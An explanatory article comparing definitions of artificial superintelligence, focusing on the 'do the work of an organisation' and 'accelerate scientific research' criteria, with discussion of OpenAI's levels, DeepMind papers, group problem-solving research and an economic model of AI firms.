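# Two definitions of superintelligence: doing the work of an organisation, and accelerating scientific research

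## How superintelligence has been defined

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability broadly, not just in one domain. There is no agreed test for it. Researchers and companies differ on which humans a system has to surpass, at which tasks and by how much, and legislators and campaigners have recently added their own definitions. Most of the older definitions compare the machine with a person. Two newer tests have roots in those definitions. Under the organisation criterion, an AI system is superintelligent if it can do the work of a whole organisation, or outperform one. The acceleration criterion is whether AI multiplies the rate of scientific and technological discovery.

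### The ultraintelligent machine and its successors

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early and much-cited definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. He wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make (reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea of a technological singularity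 to this paper.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that is better than every engineer at engineering can do the design work, but each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and his definition does not establish how fast they would follow one another. Good defined superintelligence by what the machine can do, and argued that faster invention would result. The acceleration criterion makes that result the test itself.

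Good also compared the machine with one person at a time. His phrase "any man however clever" includes the best physicist and the best lawyer, but not a laboratory or a ministry.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a looser definition in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014): any intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Such an intellect could be a program, an enhanced brain or a network of minds, and it would still qualify if it did not greatly exceed humans in an occasional domain.

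Bostrom distinguished three forms that such an intellect could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a computer emulation of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, without needing any thought that a person could not have. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. It does best on problems that split into parts which its members can solve in parallel and check separately. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The difference is comparable to the gap between humans and other animals, since a troop of chimpanzees would not work out algebra even with more time or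 more members.

Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence is the closest precursor to the organisation criterion. Bostrom recognised that human societies are already collective intelligences, and that they have become enormously more capable since the Pleistocene through population growth, writing and technology. Present-day humanity might come close to counting as a superintelligence by a Pleistocene standard. Bostrom therefore tied the definition to current levels, and any definition relative to human performance still needs to specify a date for the comparison.

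The speed and collective forms of superintelligence are fairly concrete when the system is software. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), lists the advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with more computing power. Faster or more plentiful hardware speeds up a system's internal processing. Its operators can copy it exactly, including its memory, and start or stop the copies as demand changes. The copies can also pool what they learn, including the numerical updates from training. Anyone with one capable system can therefore run as many copies as the available hardware allows, which blurs the line between an individual and a collective. The paper sets the bar for ASI above large collectives of human experts, so it doesn't have to draw that line.

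### Artificial general intelligence and its levels

Most writers place artificial general intelligence (AGI) between today's systems and superintelligence. AGI means AI roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who described systems that could be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

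Sources also differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, cites OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Genewein and colleagues require only the performance of a median person on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's standard is much higher, because a system that outperforms humans at most paid work has to beat people at the jobs they trained for, and the median person cannot do most of those jobs at all. OpenAI's AGI is therefore already partway to what others call superintelligence.

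*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a grid that rates systems by performance and generality. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the performance levels, Level 0 is no AI, and Level 1, "Emerging", matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. Levels 2 to 4, "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso", reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults respectively (a later version of the paper renamed Level 4 "Exceptional"). Level 5, "Superhuman", outperforms all humans.

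Each level appears twice, once for narrow systems and once for general ones. The table, reproduced on the website Zbigatron, lists the protein-structure program AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish as narrow systems at Level 5. Level 5 for general systems is called "Artificial Superintelligence". When the paper came out, Morris and her co-authors placed chatbots such as ChatGPT at Level 1 for general systems and marked all higher general levels as not yet achieved.

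The grid makes superintelligence a position on a scale that could in principle be measured, but the top level, "outperforms 100% of humans", is the hardest to establish. Burnell and colleagues, also writing from Google DeepMind, propose testing systems on ten cognitive faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and comparing each result with the distribution of scores in a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. They add that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability and that such a result would need further scrutiny. Requiring the system to reach the best score in the sample would be a stronger test, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

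### Four choices

A definition of superintelligence specifies, explicitly or implicitly, which humans the system is compared with, how wide a range of tasks it must outperform them on, by how much, and whether it is defined by what it can do or by the effect it has.

The result of comparing a system with humans depends heavily on which humans are chosen. Burnell and colleagues propose a sample of a thousand adults with a secondary education, which will include few research mathematicians, perhaps none. A system could outperform everyone in that sample at mathematical reasoning and still do worse than a professional mathematician. Good's definition excludes such a system because it requires a machine to surpass "any man however clever", but nobody can fully carry out that comparison, since the cleverest person at a given task may never take the test.

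Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaFold as an artificial superintelligence (ASI) because its abilities are too narrow. It is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins but useless for drafting a contract. The breadth requirement matters more as AI systems succeed at more narrow tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that AI systems can outperform the smartest humans at some of the hardest intellectual competitions, but in the same passage it called AI systems "spikey", with serious weaknesses. If superintelligence did not require breadth, OpenAI's claim about competitions would mean that it already exists.

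Good wrote "far surpass" and Bostrom "greatly exceeds", but neither gave a number for the margin over humans. Level 5 of Morris and colleagues requires only that a system outperform everyone, by any margin. Genewein and colleagues consider a system that performs at the level of a human expert, and no higher, across a very broad set of tasks. No human is an expert in everything, so no human could match the system as a whole. They concede that this would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI, but don't discuss it further. On the grid it would be an Expert or Virtuoso AGI. Margin and breadth can therefore trade off against each other, so a definition needs to specify both to set a clear threshold.

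A capability definition concerns what a system can do when someone tries it, while an effect definition concerns what changes in the world because people use it. Morris and colleagues explicitly chose capability. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google DeepMind* reports their principles that it is enough to demonstrate that a system can perform the tasks at the required level, and that deployment should not be part of the definition. This is a sensible choice because a company may keep a very capable system in the laboratory for legal or safety reasons, which doesn't make the system less capable. Under an effect definition, that system would not count until it was released. A modest tool used by millions can also change more than a brilliant one that nobody has permission to use.

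### OpenAI's definition of April 2026

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First*, a policy paper OpenAI released on April 6, 2026, defines superintelligence as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". Comparing AI systems with people who also use AI can set a much higher bar than comparing them with unaided people. The definition appears in the paper's opening, which Patheos' *OpenAI’s Proposed “Industrial Policy”* reproduces. OpenAI's web announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), mentions superintelligence without defining it.

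OpenAI's test is harder to pass than Good's because it compares an AI system with people who are also using AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best specialists score 70 out of 100 on a demanding task when working alone, an AI system scores 80 on its own, and specialists using the system score 88. The system beats the cleverest people working alone, which is the comparison Good had in mind, but it falls eight points short on OpenAI's test. Next year's system may score 90 and still fail, because specialists using it may score 93.

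OpenAI's definition, which compares an AI system with people assisted by AI, also has a logical problem. If specialists always have access to the same system and know when to leave its answer alone, they can do at least as well as the system by submitting its answer, so it can match them but never outperform them. The system could outperform them if their assistant were an older or weaker AI, but then the standard would depend on which AI they used. It could also outperform them if they made good answers worse by changing them, but then the test would partly measure human judgement. OpenAI's sentence does not specify either reading.

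Genewein and colleagues discuss an extreme form of the same problem, in which people could in theory reach superintelligent performance on any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task. They regard this as against the spirit of the term, and their own definition limits the humans to technology available at a fixed past date. They also consider an alternative, "human obsolescence", under which a system counts as ASI when it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. OpenAI's wording is roughly equivalent to this if the humans always get the best available AI. That bar would be higher, possibly much higher, than the one Genewein and colleagues adopted.

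Press coverage mostly left out the clause. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, described superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans. The system in the invented example above would meet Goldman's definition for that task but not OpenAI's. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) used the word in its usual sense, software that can outperform humans at all kinds of tasks, and didn't mention the smartest humans. Katherine Forrest and Scott Caravello, lawyers who host a podcast on AI, noticed the new wording. In *Superintelligence Status Report*, Caravello called it "a bit of a new definition", and Forrest remarked that as people raise the bar for AGI, the bar for superintelligence goes up with it.

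The definition doesn't specify a range of tasks, so readers have to judge how broad a system's abilities must be. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI's paper supported its claim that the transition had begun by pointing to frontier systems that have gone from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, with projects of several months expected to follow. Those figures measure how long the work takes a person, whereas the definition depends on how the system would perform against a person using it.

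### Where the two criteria come from

The two criteria appear together most clearly in OpenAI's five-level scale for tracking its own progress, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its employees. Level 1 is "Chatbots", AI that can hold a conversation. Level 2 is "Reasoners", which solve problems at a human level. Level 3 is "Agents", which can take actions on a user's behalf. Level 4 is "Innovators", AI that can aid in invention. Level 5, the highest, is "Organizations", AI that can do the work of an organisation.

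The public learned of OpenAI's scale through the press, in one-line descriptions that do not use the word superintelligence. Reading Levels 4 and 5 as definitions of superintelligence is therefore an interpretation, and a generous one for Level 4. A system that suggests one useful compound to a chemist has aided invention, but the acceleration criterion requires discovery as a whole to go several times faster. OpenAI placed aiding invention below running an organisation, which suggests that it expected systems to aid invention first.

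Other statements by OpenAI come closer to defining superintelligence by these criteria. In a May 2023 post on governing superintelligence, the company's leaders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would be better than experts in most fields and would match the "productive activity" of one of the largest companies of the time. A commenter on *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*, a link to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said this was not even a reasonable description of superintelligence and doubted that the company's leaders believed it themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of superintelligence in terms of the rate of scientific progress.

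On the four choices the two criteria come out very differently.

| Choice | Organisation criterion | Acceleration criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | A human organisation, with its division of labour and its tools | The pace of research without the AI |
| Breadth of tasks | Everything the chosen organisation does | Research and development |
| Margin of superiority | Equality ("do the work of") or superiority ("outperform") | A multiple of the earlier rate; the number varies by source |
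| Capability or effect | Capability: a trial can show it | Effect: it appears only once people use the AI |

The scientific research criterion may not require the breadth that superintelligence ordinarily implies. A large collection of narrow programs, each as specialised as AlphaFold, might together speed up science considerably even if none of them exceeded human ability broadly. The breadth required by the organisation criterion depends entirely on which organisation is chosen, and that could be one as small as a two-person bookkeeping firm.

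## The organisation criterion and its hard cases

Writers on superintelligence have used at least four versions of the organisation criterion. The versions differ in the size of the organisation and in whether the system must match or outperform it, and the weakest and strongest have very little in common.

### Four versions

The weakest version of the organisation criterion is the replacement version, in which an AI system does all the work of an organisation about as well as the people did. Any organisation counts. Read literally, OpenAI's Level 5, AI that can do the work of an organisation, requires no more than this.

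The corporation-sized version adds scale, and comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever forecast that AI might combine expert skill in most domains with the output of one of today's largest corporations. They defined superintelligence itself much more vaguely, as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI".

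If the forecast is used as a test, a system could pass the half about productive activity without passing the half about expert skill, by doing a very large amount of ordinary work. Altman and his co-authors also didn't specify how to measure productive activity. Suppose AI takes over the work of 100,000 bookkeepers and its owner charges a hundredth of the old price. The operation would be the size of a very large corporation if measured by hours of labour replaced, but the size of a firm of 1,000 bookkeepers if measured by revenue.

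Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar, which can be called the expert-collective version. Their ASI has to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. It should also be perhaps ten or more times faster. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work over the decade, and the system would have to beat their result within about a year. Genewein and colleagues chose the group size to match an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, and they require the advantage to hold across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

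They define a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve if it recruited from the entire human population, whether that result comes from one individual or a group of the ideal size. This sets a high bar for the system. If a committee would play worse chess than its strongest member, for example, the system has to beat the strongest member.

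Genewein and colleagues fix the experts' technology at 2010 so that the bar does not rise whenever people's tools improve, and so that the experts can't build an ASI and hand it the problem. With 2010 technology, the experts have search engines and statistical software but no large language models. Genewein and colleagues judge that the experts could not build an ASI within their ten years. The history of AI partly supports this judgment, since researchers did not build one between 2010 and 2020. But those researchers were not a single well-coordinated group with one goal.

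The fixed date makes the comparison impossible to run, because no one can assemble the experts and take the last sixteen years of technology away from them. The nearest substitute is an AI solution to a problem that a whole field worked on through the 2010s without solving. One candidate is the finite-time blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which Genewein and colleagues list among OpenAI's recent AI results. Several such results would be good evidence of ability in mathematics, but rather weak evidence that an AI could run a hospital.

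The human-obsolescence version, under which people can add virtually nothing to what the system does alone, avoids dates. Genewein and colleagues kept their own definition for two reasons. First, the human-obsolescence version sets a very high bar. A system could outperform every research field on Earth and still fail because specialists working with it did slightly better than it did alone. Second, the idea is easy to misread. Even if people could add no useful thinking to a powerful ASI, they would still be needed to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile, so they would be far from obsolete.

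The second reason is mostly an objection to the name. The first matters more. A high bar is not a fault in itself, but Genewein and colleagues wanted a definition that marks a clear step beyond AGI, and the human-obsolescence version might leave several such steps without a name.

### A shop, ten thousand workers and a board that only signs

An AI agent already runs a small shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how autonomous AI systems behave in real situations, signed a three-year lease on the shop and left the rest to an agent called Luna. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna designed the venue, posted job listings and held phone interviews to hire human staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and vendors, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

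Andon Market does not yet meet the replacement version, unless physical work doesn't count. Its AI agent, Luna, does the work of a manager, or "effectively" of a chief executive, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) put it. The founders are free to sit back and observe, as Leib (2026) described in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, but the shop would have to close if the attendants went home. Ordering too many candles matters less, because human shopkeepers also order too much stock, and the replacement version only requires the system to do about as well as they would.

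Suppose a better agent, with robots, did everything in a shop that two people used to run. It would fully meet the replacement version, but hardly anyone would call it superintelligent, since two people of ordinary ability had done the same work. The replacement version tests whether AI can do a range of ordinary tasks without human help. That is useful to know, but a system well below AGI could pass the test.

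Suppose an AI system is as good as an average office worker and its owner runs ten thousand copies. Together they could process the claims of a large insurer, and with enough copies they might match the output of one of the largest corporations. They would then meet the corporation-sized version's requirement for quantity of work but not its requirement for expert skill. Their total output would also depend on how well they worked together. In the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), competence raises output per worker, while coordination determines the best size of a firm.

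In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles used a toy model to explore how far numbers could make up for the lack of expertise. Each person suggests one idea, and the team keeps the best. The quality of ideas follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. With those parameters, the expected quality of the best idea is about 111 for two people, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand. Ten thousand people would reach about 177, only 12 points more than a thousand. Miles's simulation gives lower figures for the first three team sizes, about 107, 125 and 135, which would fit a standard deviation roughly half as large.

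The model assumes that people's suggestions are independent, though Miles acknowledges that they aren't. Copies of a single AI system are likely to be even more alike. If three quarters of the variance in quality were common to all the copies, the gain from numbers would halve, and ten thousand copies would reach about 139, no better than two dozen independent people. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists who tried to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. That is an intuition rather than a finding, but the toy model is consistent with it. Ten thousand average workers would not meet the expert-collective version of the criterion.

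A third case is a firm in which AI does all the work except signing off decisions. Human directors approve each decision because the law requires a human signature, and they never refuse. They contribute nothing beyond their signatures, so it seems wrong that the firm fails even the replacement version on a strict reading, which counts signing as part of its work. A better test is to remove the directors' judgement and see whether the firm does any worse. If it doesn't, the AI was already doing the work. This applies the human-obsolescence test to a single firm, where it is much easier to carry out than across all tasks.

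Directors who read what they sign may reject the AI's best plans. Miles argues that a company's strategy is limited by what its decision-makers can recognise as good. His example is move 37 in the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but it more or less won the game. A board of Go experts would probably have vetoed it. The same AI could therefore take a firm well beyond human strategy if the directors sign everything, but not if they check its plans. Under a capability definition, the AI is equally capable in both cases. Careful directors also slow the firm down, because no process can respond faster than its slowest necessary step. An AI that plans in minutes may wait weeks for a board meeting, and the firm could lose the tenfold speed advantage that the expert-collective version requires.

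The last hard case is whether a million copies count as one system. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances that interact with the world in parallel, and nothing in the other versions rules this out. But if copies count, whether a system meets the criterion depends on how many copies someone can pay for. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A small business could then afford to run a collective that only a very rich company could run today, even though the collective's software had not improved. The organisation criterion therefore needs to specify a budget as well as an organisation.

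### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

A common objection to the organisation criterion is that organisations themselves are already superintelligent, so that the bar was met long before AI. Miles describes the argument before criticising it, and *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* defends part of it. In steps, it runs as follows:

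1. A superintelligence is an agent that outperforms individual humans across a range of cognitive tasks.
2. A corporation is an agent. It makes decisions and acts on the world to achieve goals, and economists routinely model organisations as having preferences.
3. A corporation is generally intelligent, because it can use the general intelligence of its employees.
4. A corporation outperforms any individual at many cognitive tasks. No single engineer could design a rocket as good as one from SpaceX.
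5. Corporations are therefore superintelligent, and an AI system that matched one would reach a level that already exists.

Miles mentions that some people who accept the argument conclude that society should control corporations much more tightly, while others conclude that superintelligence is nothing to worry about, since corporations have made people richer without killing everyone.

Step 2 is roughly right, although a corporation is not a very unified agent. For example, an executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of personal legal liability. Step 3 is hard to dispute. The problem is the phrase "a range of" in step 1. As Miles points out, a calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, but nobody calls it a superintelligence. Most definitions require superiority in virtually all domains, which step 4 does not establish. According to the organisations essay, Luke Muehlhauser,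 a researcher on AI risk, made the related objection in conversation that organisations are less versatile than human beings.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the fullest reply. It separates tasks that many people can work on in parallel from tasks they can't. Engineers can design an airliner in parallel, and Boeing's best design is far superior to anything one of its engineers could produce alone. Playing Go can't be divided up in this way. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked out its strongest player, but it would not have played far above that person's level and would have lost to the world champion. In chess, Garry Kasparov beat a team of people from around the world who cooperated over the internet.

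On this account, organisations add labour but not much insight beyond that of their best members. Specialists can together cover more fields than any individual, but this doesn't raise the group's ability in any one field. A group also can't think faster than the people in it. For example, a company can't play great chess at one second per move, even if it can serve coffee in thousands of places at once.

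Arbital also claims that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that corporations are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee. This is plausible, but no measurements support it. Go is also unusually hard to divide among several people, whereas strategy in a real company includes a good deal of market research and financial analysis that people can divide up.

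Even with that reservation, the reply defeats the objection as a claim about superintelligence in general. No existing corporation meets the expert-collective version, because none can recruit the best people in the world for every task, let alone beat such a group in a tenth of the time.

The objection is stronger against the weaker versions of the criterion, which require an AI system to do the work of an organisation or to carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations. Human groups pass both tests by definition, so passing doesn't by itself prove superhuman intelligence, though it would be new for a machine to pass. An AI system with a corporation's output might also lack a corporation's weaknesses. Arbital lists faster thinking and copies that cooperate perfectly among the possible differences, but these would need separate evidence.

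### Whether a group can exceed its best member

The reply to the corporations argument depends on the claim that a group does little better than its best member on tasks that don't divide easily. A well-known result seems to contradict this. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled people as search procedures and found that a team of randomly chosen agents did better than a team of the best individual performers. The paper's explanation was that the best performers tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places.

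*Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, repeated the simulation. Agents search for a high value on a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random value from 1 to 100. Each agent has three different numbers between 1 and 12, which makes 1,320 possible agents. An agent with the numbers 4, 12 and 5 looks 4 steps ahead, moves there if the value is higher, then looks 12 steps ahead, and so on until none of its numbers leads to a higher value. In a group, each agent starts from where the previous one got stuck. Over 1,000 runs, groups of nine random agents averaged 94.82, against 92.53 for the nine best agents, and the random group did better in 97.6% of runs.

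The effect holds in the model, but it depends on the landscape. When the values are random, the best agents on one landscape do no better than others on the next, so their success reflects luck rather than expertise. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values and success on one landscape carried over better to another. Groups of the best agents then beat random groups, but random groups won again when the pool of possible search numbers was larger. Mixed groups of experts and random agents did particularly well when the agents searched simultaneously rather than in turn.

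Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that it is false as stated, because it needs the extra assumption that no two answers have the same value, and that it is trivial once that assumption is added. The theorem assumes that no agent can always find the best answer alone, that wherever one agent gets stuck another can make progress, and that many copies of an agent perform exactly like one copy. Its team of top performers consists, with high probability, of copies of the single best agent, so the team does no better than that agent. A group that contains every kind of agent always finds the best answer. The theorem therefore describes a group that beats its best member, but only because its assumptions guarantee that result.

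*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates this with an example. There are four possible answers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The best solver can turn *a* into *b* and *c* into *d*, but can't improve on *b*. A weaker solver can only turn *b* into *c*. Averaged over the four starting points, the best solver alone scores 0.75 and the weaker one about 0.69. Working in turn, the two always reach *d*. Ten thousand copies of the best solver starting at *a* all stop at *b*.

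So a group can exceed its best member even on a problem its members cannot split up, provided one member can continue where another gets stuck. The example also assumes that both solvers agree on which answers are better and never make an answer worse. Real organisations often fail at this, as Miles's point about decision-makers suggests. Romaniega proves a theorem of the same form in which ability beats diversity, under assumptions he considers more realistic, such as a limited supply of copies.

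According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier studies found that diversity matters more than ability when a group estimates a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

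Arbital's account is therefore too pessimistic in general, but probably about right for the hardest intellectual problems. A commenter on AISafety.info's article suggests that a sufficiently clever organisation of human-level minds might imitate a single greater mind. This research doesn't rule that out, but no known company works that way.

For AI, much depends on whether the copies are identical. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times. An operator can avoid this by giving the copies different instructions or, as Genewein and colleagues describe, by training some as specialists and copying those. Ten thousand copies of an average worker would then be more like a workforce with several professions. They would still need a way to recognise the best answer when one of them found it.

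### Whether OpenAI's Level 5 is superintelligence

The same uncertainty affects the top of OpenAI's five-level scale. One critic argued that the upper levels already describe superintelligence, although OpenAI reportedly presented the scale as a measure of progress towards "human-level" AI. Using Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, the critic reasoned that an AI system that replaces a whole organisation would be a collective superintelligence, because it would combine many smaller intelligences, and that an AI that produces innovations beyond human reach might be a quality superintelligence. The critic also allowed that OpenAI may have meant only systems as capable as existing organisations, in which case Level 5 might not be superintelligence.

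The critic also doubted that AI would reach the levels in order. Many grocery stores, taxi companies and factories operate without employing anyone with a doctorate, so AI might reach Level 5 before it could innovate at Level 4.

A commenter replied that none of the five levels is superintelligence, and that the ability to run organisations would be a step towards it. In the commenter's view, AI that could both run organisations and reason at the level of a researcher would do research much faster than humans can, which would soon lead to superintelligence.

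The reply is more convincing on the definition. Bostrom reserved the term collective superintelligence for systems far more powerful than any existing human group, but "can do the work of an organisation" only requires a system to equal one. An AI that ran a taxi company would reach Level 5 on the literal reading and still fall far short of Bostrom's standard. The prediction that superintelligence would soon follow is harder to assess, and it depends on the condition about research. Unlike an AI that ran only a taxi company, one that ran a leading AI laboratory could work on its own successor.

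## What an organisation needs beyond capable members

Running a laboratory or a taxi company takes workers who can do the tasks and some way of getting them to work together. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind model these needs separately as competence, which is how well agents do the individual tasks of a job, and coordination, which is how well they work together. An AI system could be far ahead of people in competence but behind them in coordination. Tests of individual ability would then be a poor guide to whether it could do the work of an organisation.

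### The model and its example

The example has fourteen people and two tasks, coding and writing. Six coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers have the reverse, and two coordinators have a skill of 1 at both. To find a firm's competence, Imas, Koh and Legg average its members' skills at each task and take the harmonic mean of the two averages:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

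The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a firm that is bad at either task does badly overall. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), which is 1.8, and hiring more coders doesn't raise it. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each task and has a competence of 5, although no member exceeds 1.8 alone. Imas and his co-authors call this "mosaic intelligence".

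Suppose an AI has a skill of 3 at both tasks, and so a competence of 3. It would beat each of the fourteen people working alone, but at equal coordination it would lose to a coder and a writer working together. An employer who saw only the individual scores would choose the AI over the better-performing pair.

Coordination is a single number, 0.75 for coders and writers and 0.97 for coordinators, and a firm has the average of its members. For a firm of m workers with average coordination c, the formula is:

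output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing the work. It rises quickly as a small firm grows, then levels off at about 5.75. The last term combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues. When c is below 1, the loss is greater than the benefit, so the term shrinks as the firm grows.

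Output per worker peaks when the proportional gain from one more worker, 1.75/(1 + m)², equals the proportional loss, (1 − c)/(1 + m). Solving for m gives:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

The best firm size is 6 when coordination is 0.75, 16.5 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. When coordination is exactly 1, output per worker rises with firm size towards a limit it never reaches, and when coordination is above 1, output per worker rises without limit. Competence doesn't appear in the formula for the best size, so doubling everyone's competence doubles output but doesn't change the best size.

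A coder produces 3.6 units alone, 5.0 in a firm of six coders and 4.8 in a firm of twelve, so twelve coders produce more as two firms of six than as one firm. In a balanced firm of three coders and three writers, each person produces 13.8 units. A coordinator working alone would produce about 2.3 units, less than anyone else, but adding her to the balanced firm raises its total output by about 8.3 units because the others then work together better.

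### Four regimes of AI

Firms in the example can also run any number of copies of an AI agent, at a cost of 1 per copy. Imas, Koh and Legg distinguish four regimes:

- **Minimal AGI** at least matches the average person working alone, both in competence (about 1.69) and in coordination (about 0.78). Its task skills do not exceed the best human's 9, and its coordination is below 1.
- **Supercompetent AI** exceeds every human at both tasks, but its coordination is no higher than 1.
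- **Supercooperative AI** has coordination above 1 but does not exceed the best human at every task.
- **ASI** exceeds every human at both tasks and in coordination, and its coordination is above 1.

They then work out who is employed, and at what wage, for one AI in each regime. Output sells in a very large market and in a niche market that buys at most 200 units. Before AI arrives, specialists (the coders and writers) earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41. Anyone can earn 0.25 by staying out.

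| | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent | Supercooperative | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skill at each task | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI coordination | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Best size of an AI-only firm | 7 copies | 7 copies | No limit | No limit |
| Specialists employed (of 12) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Specialist wage | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinators employed (of 2) | 2 | 2 | about 1 | 0 |
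| Coordinator wage | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The supercompetent AI is a third better than the best human at each task, and each copy in a team of seven produces 35.2 units, compared with 13.8 for a person in a balanced firm. Every human still has a job. Coordinators keep theirs because they make teams of AI copies work better. Specialists keep theirs because their pay has collapsed to 0.39, while a copy costs 1, so their jobs are only weakly protected.

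Such an AI might also fail to replace an organisation if the organisation is large. With ten thousand copies in one firm, output would fall to about 9.2 per copy on the same formula. A hypothetical human organisation of the same size, with the balanced team's competence of 5 and management good enough to raise its coordination to 0.97, would produce about 21.8 per person. To match that, the AI would need a skill of about 28 at both tasks, three times the best human's.

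The AI's owner can avoid the problem by running some 1,400 separate teams of seven, each at full productivity. Similarly, in the model, as long as AI coordination is below 1, more small AI firms enter as a market grows, and no single firm supplies much of it. Low coordination is therefore an obstacle mainly for work that cannot be split among organisations that hardly communicate. Separate teams could process an insurer's claims, but they could not design an aircraft or an operating system, because the parts have to fit together.

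In the supercooperative case, the AI has a skill of only 1.69 at each task, far below that of a balanced human team, yet a hundred copies would produce about 150 units each. In a large enough market, one giant AI firm ends up supplying almost everything. An AI can also displace people without coordination above 1. In a variant where people can earn 1 elsewhere, Imas, Koh and Legg fix the AI's skill at 4, below the balanced team's 5, and raise its coordination from 0.80. Near 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, and the employment of specialists drops from twelve to zero.

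These AIs outperform human organisations by the organisation criterion, but they would not be superintelligent by most definitions that compare a machine with a person, because any good coder codes better than they do.

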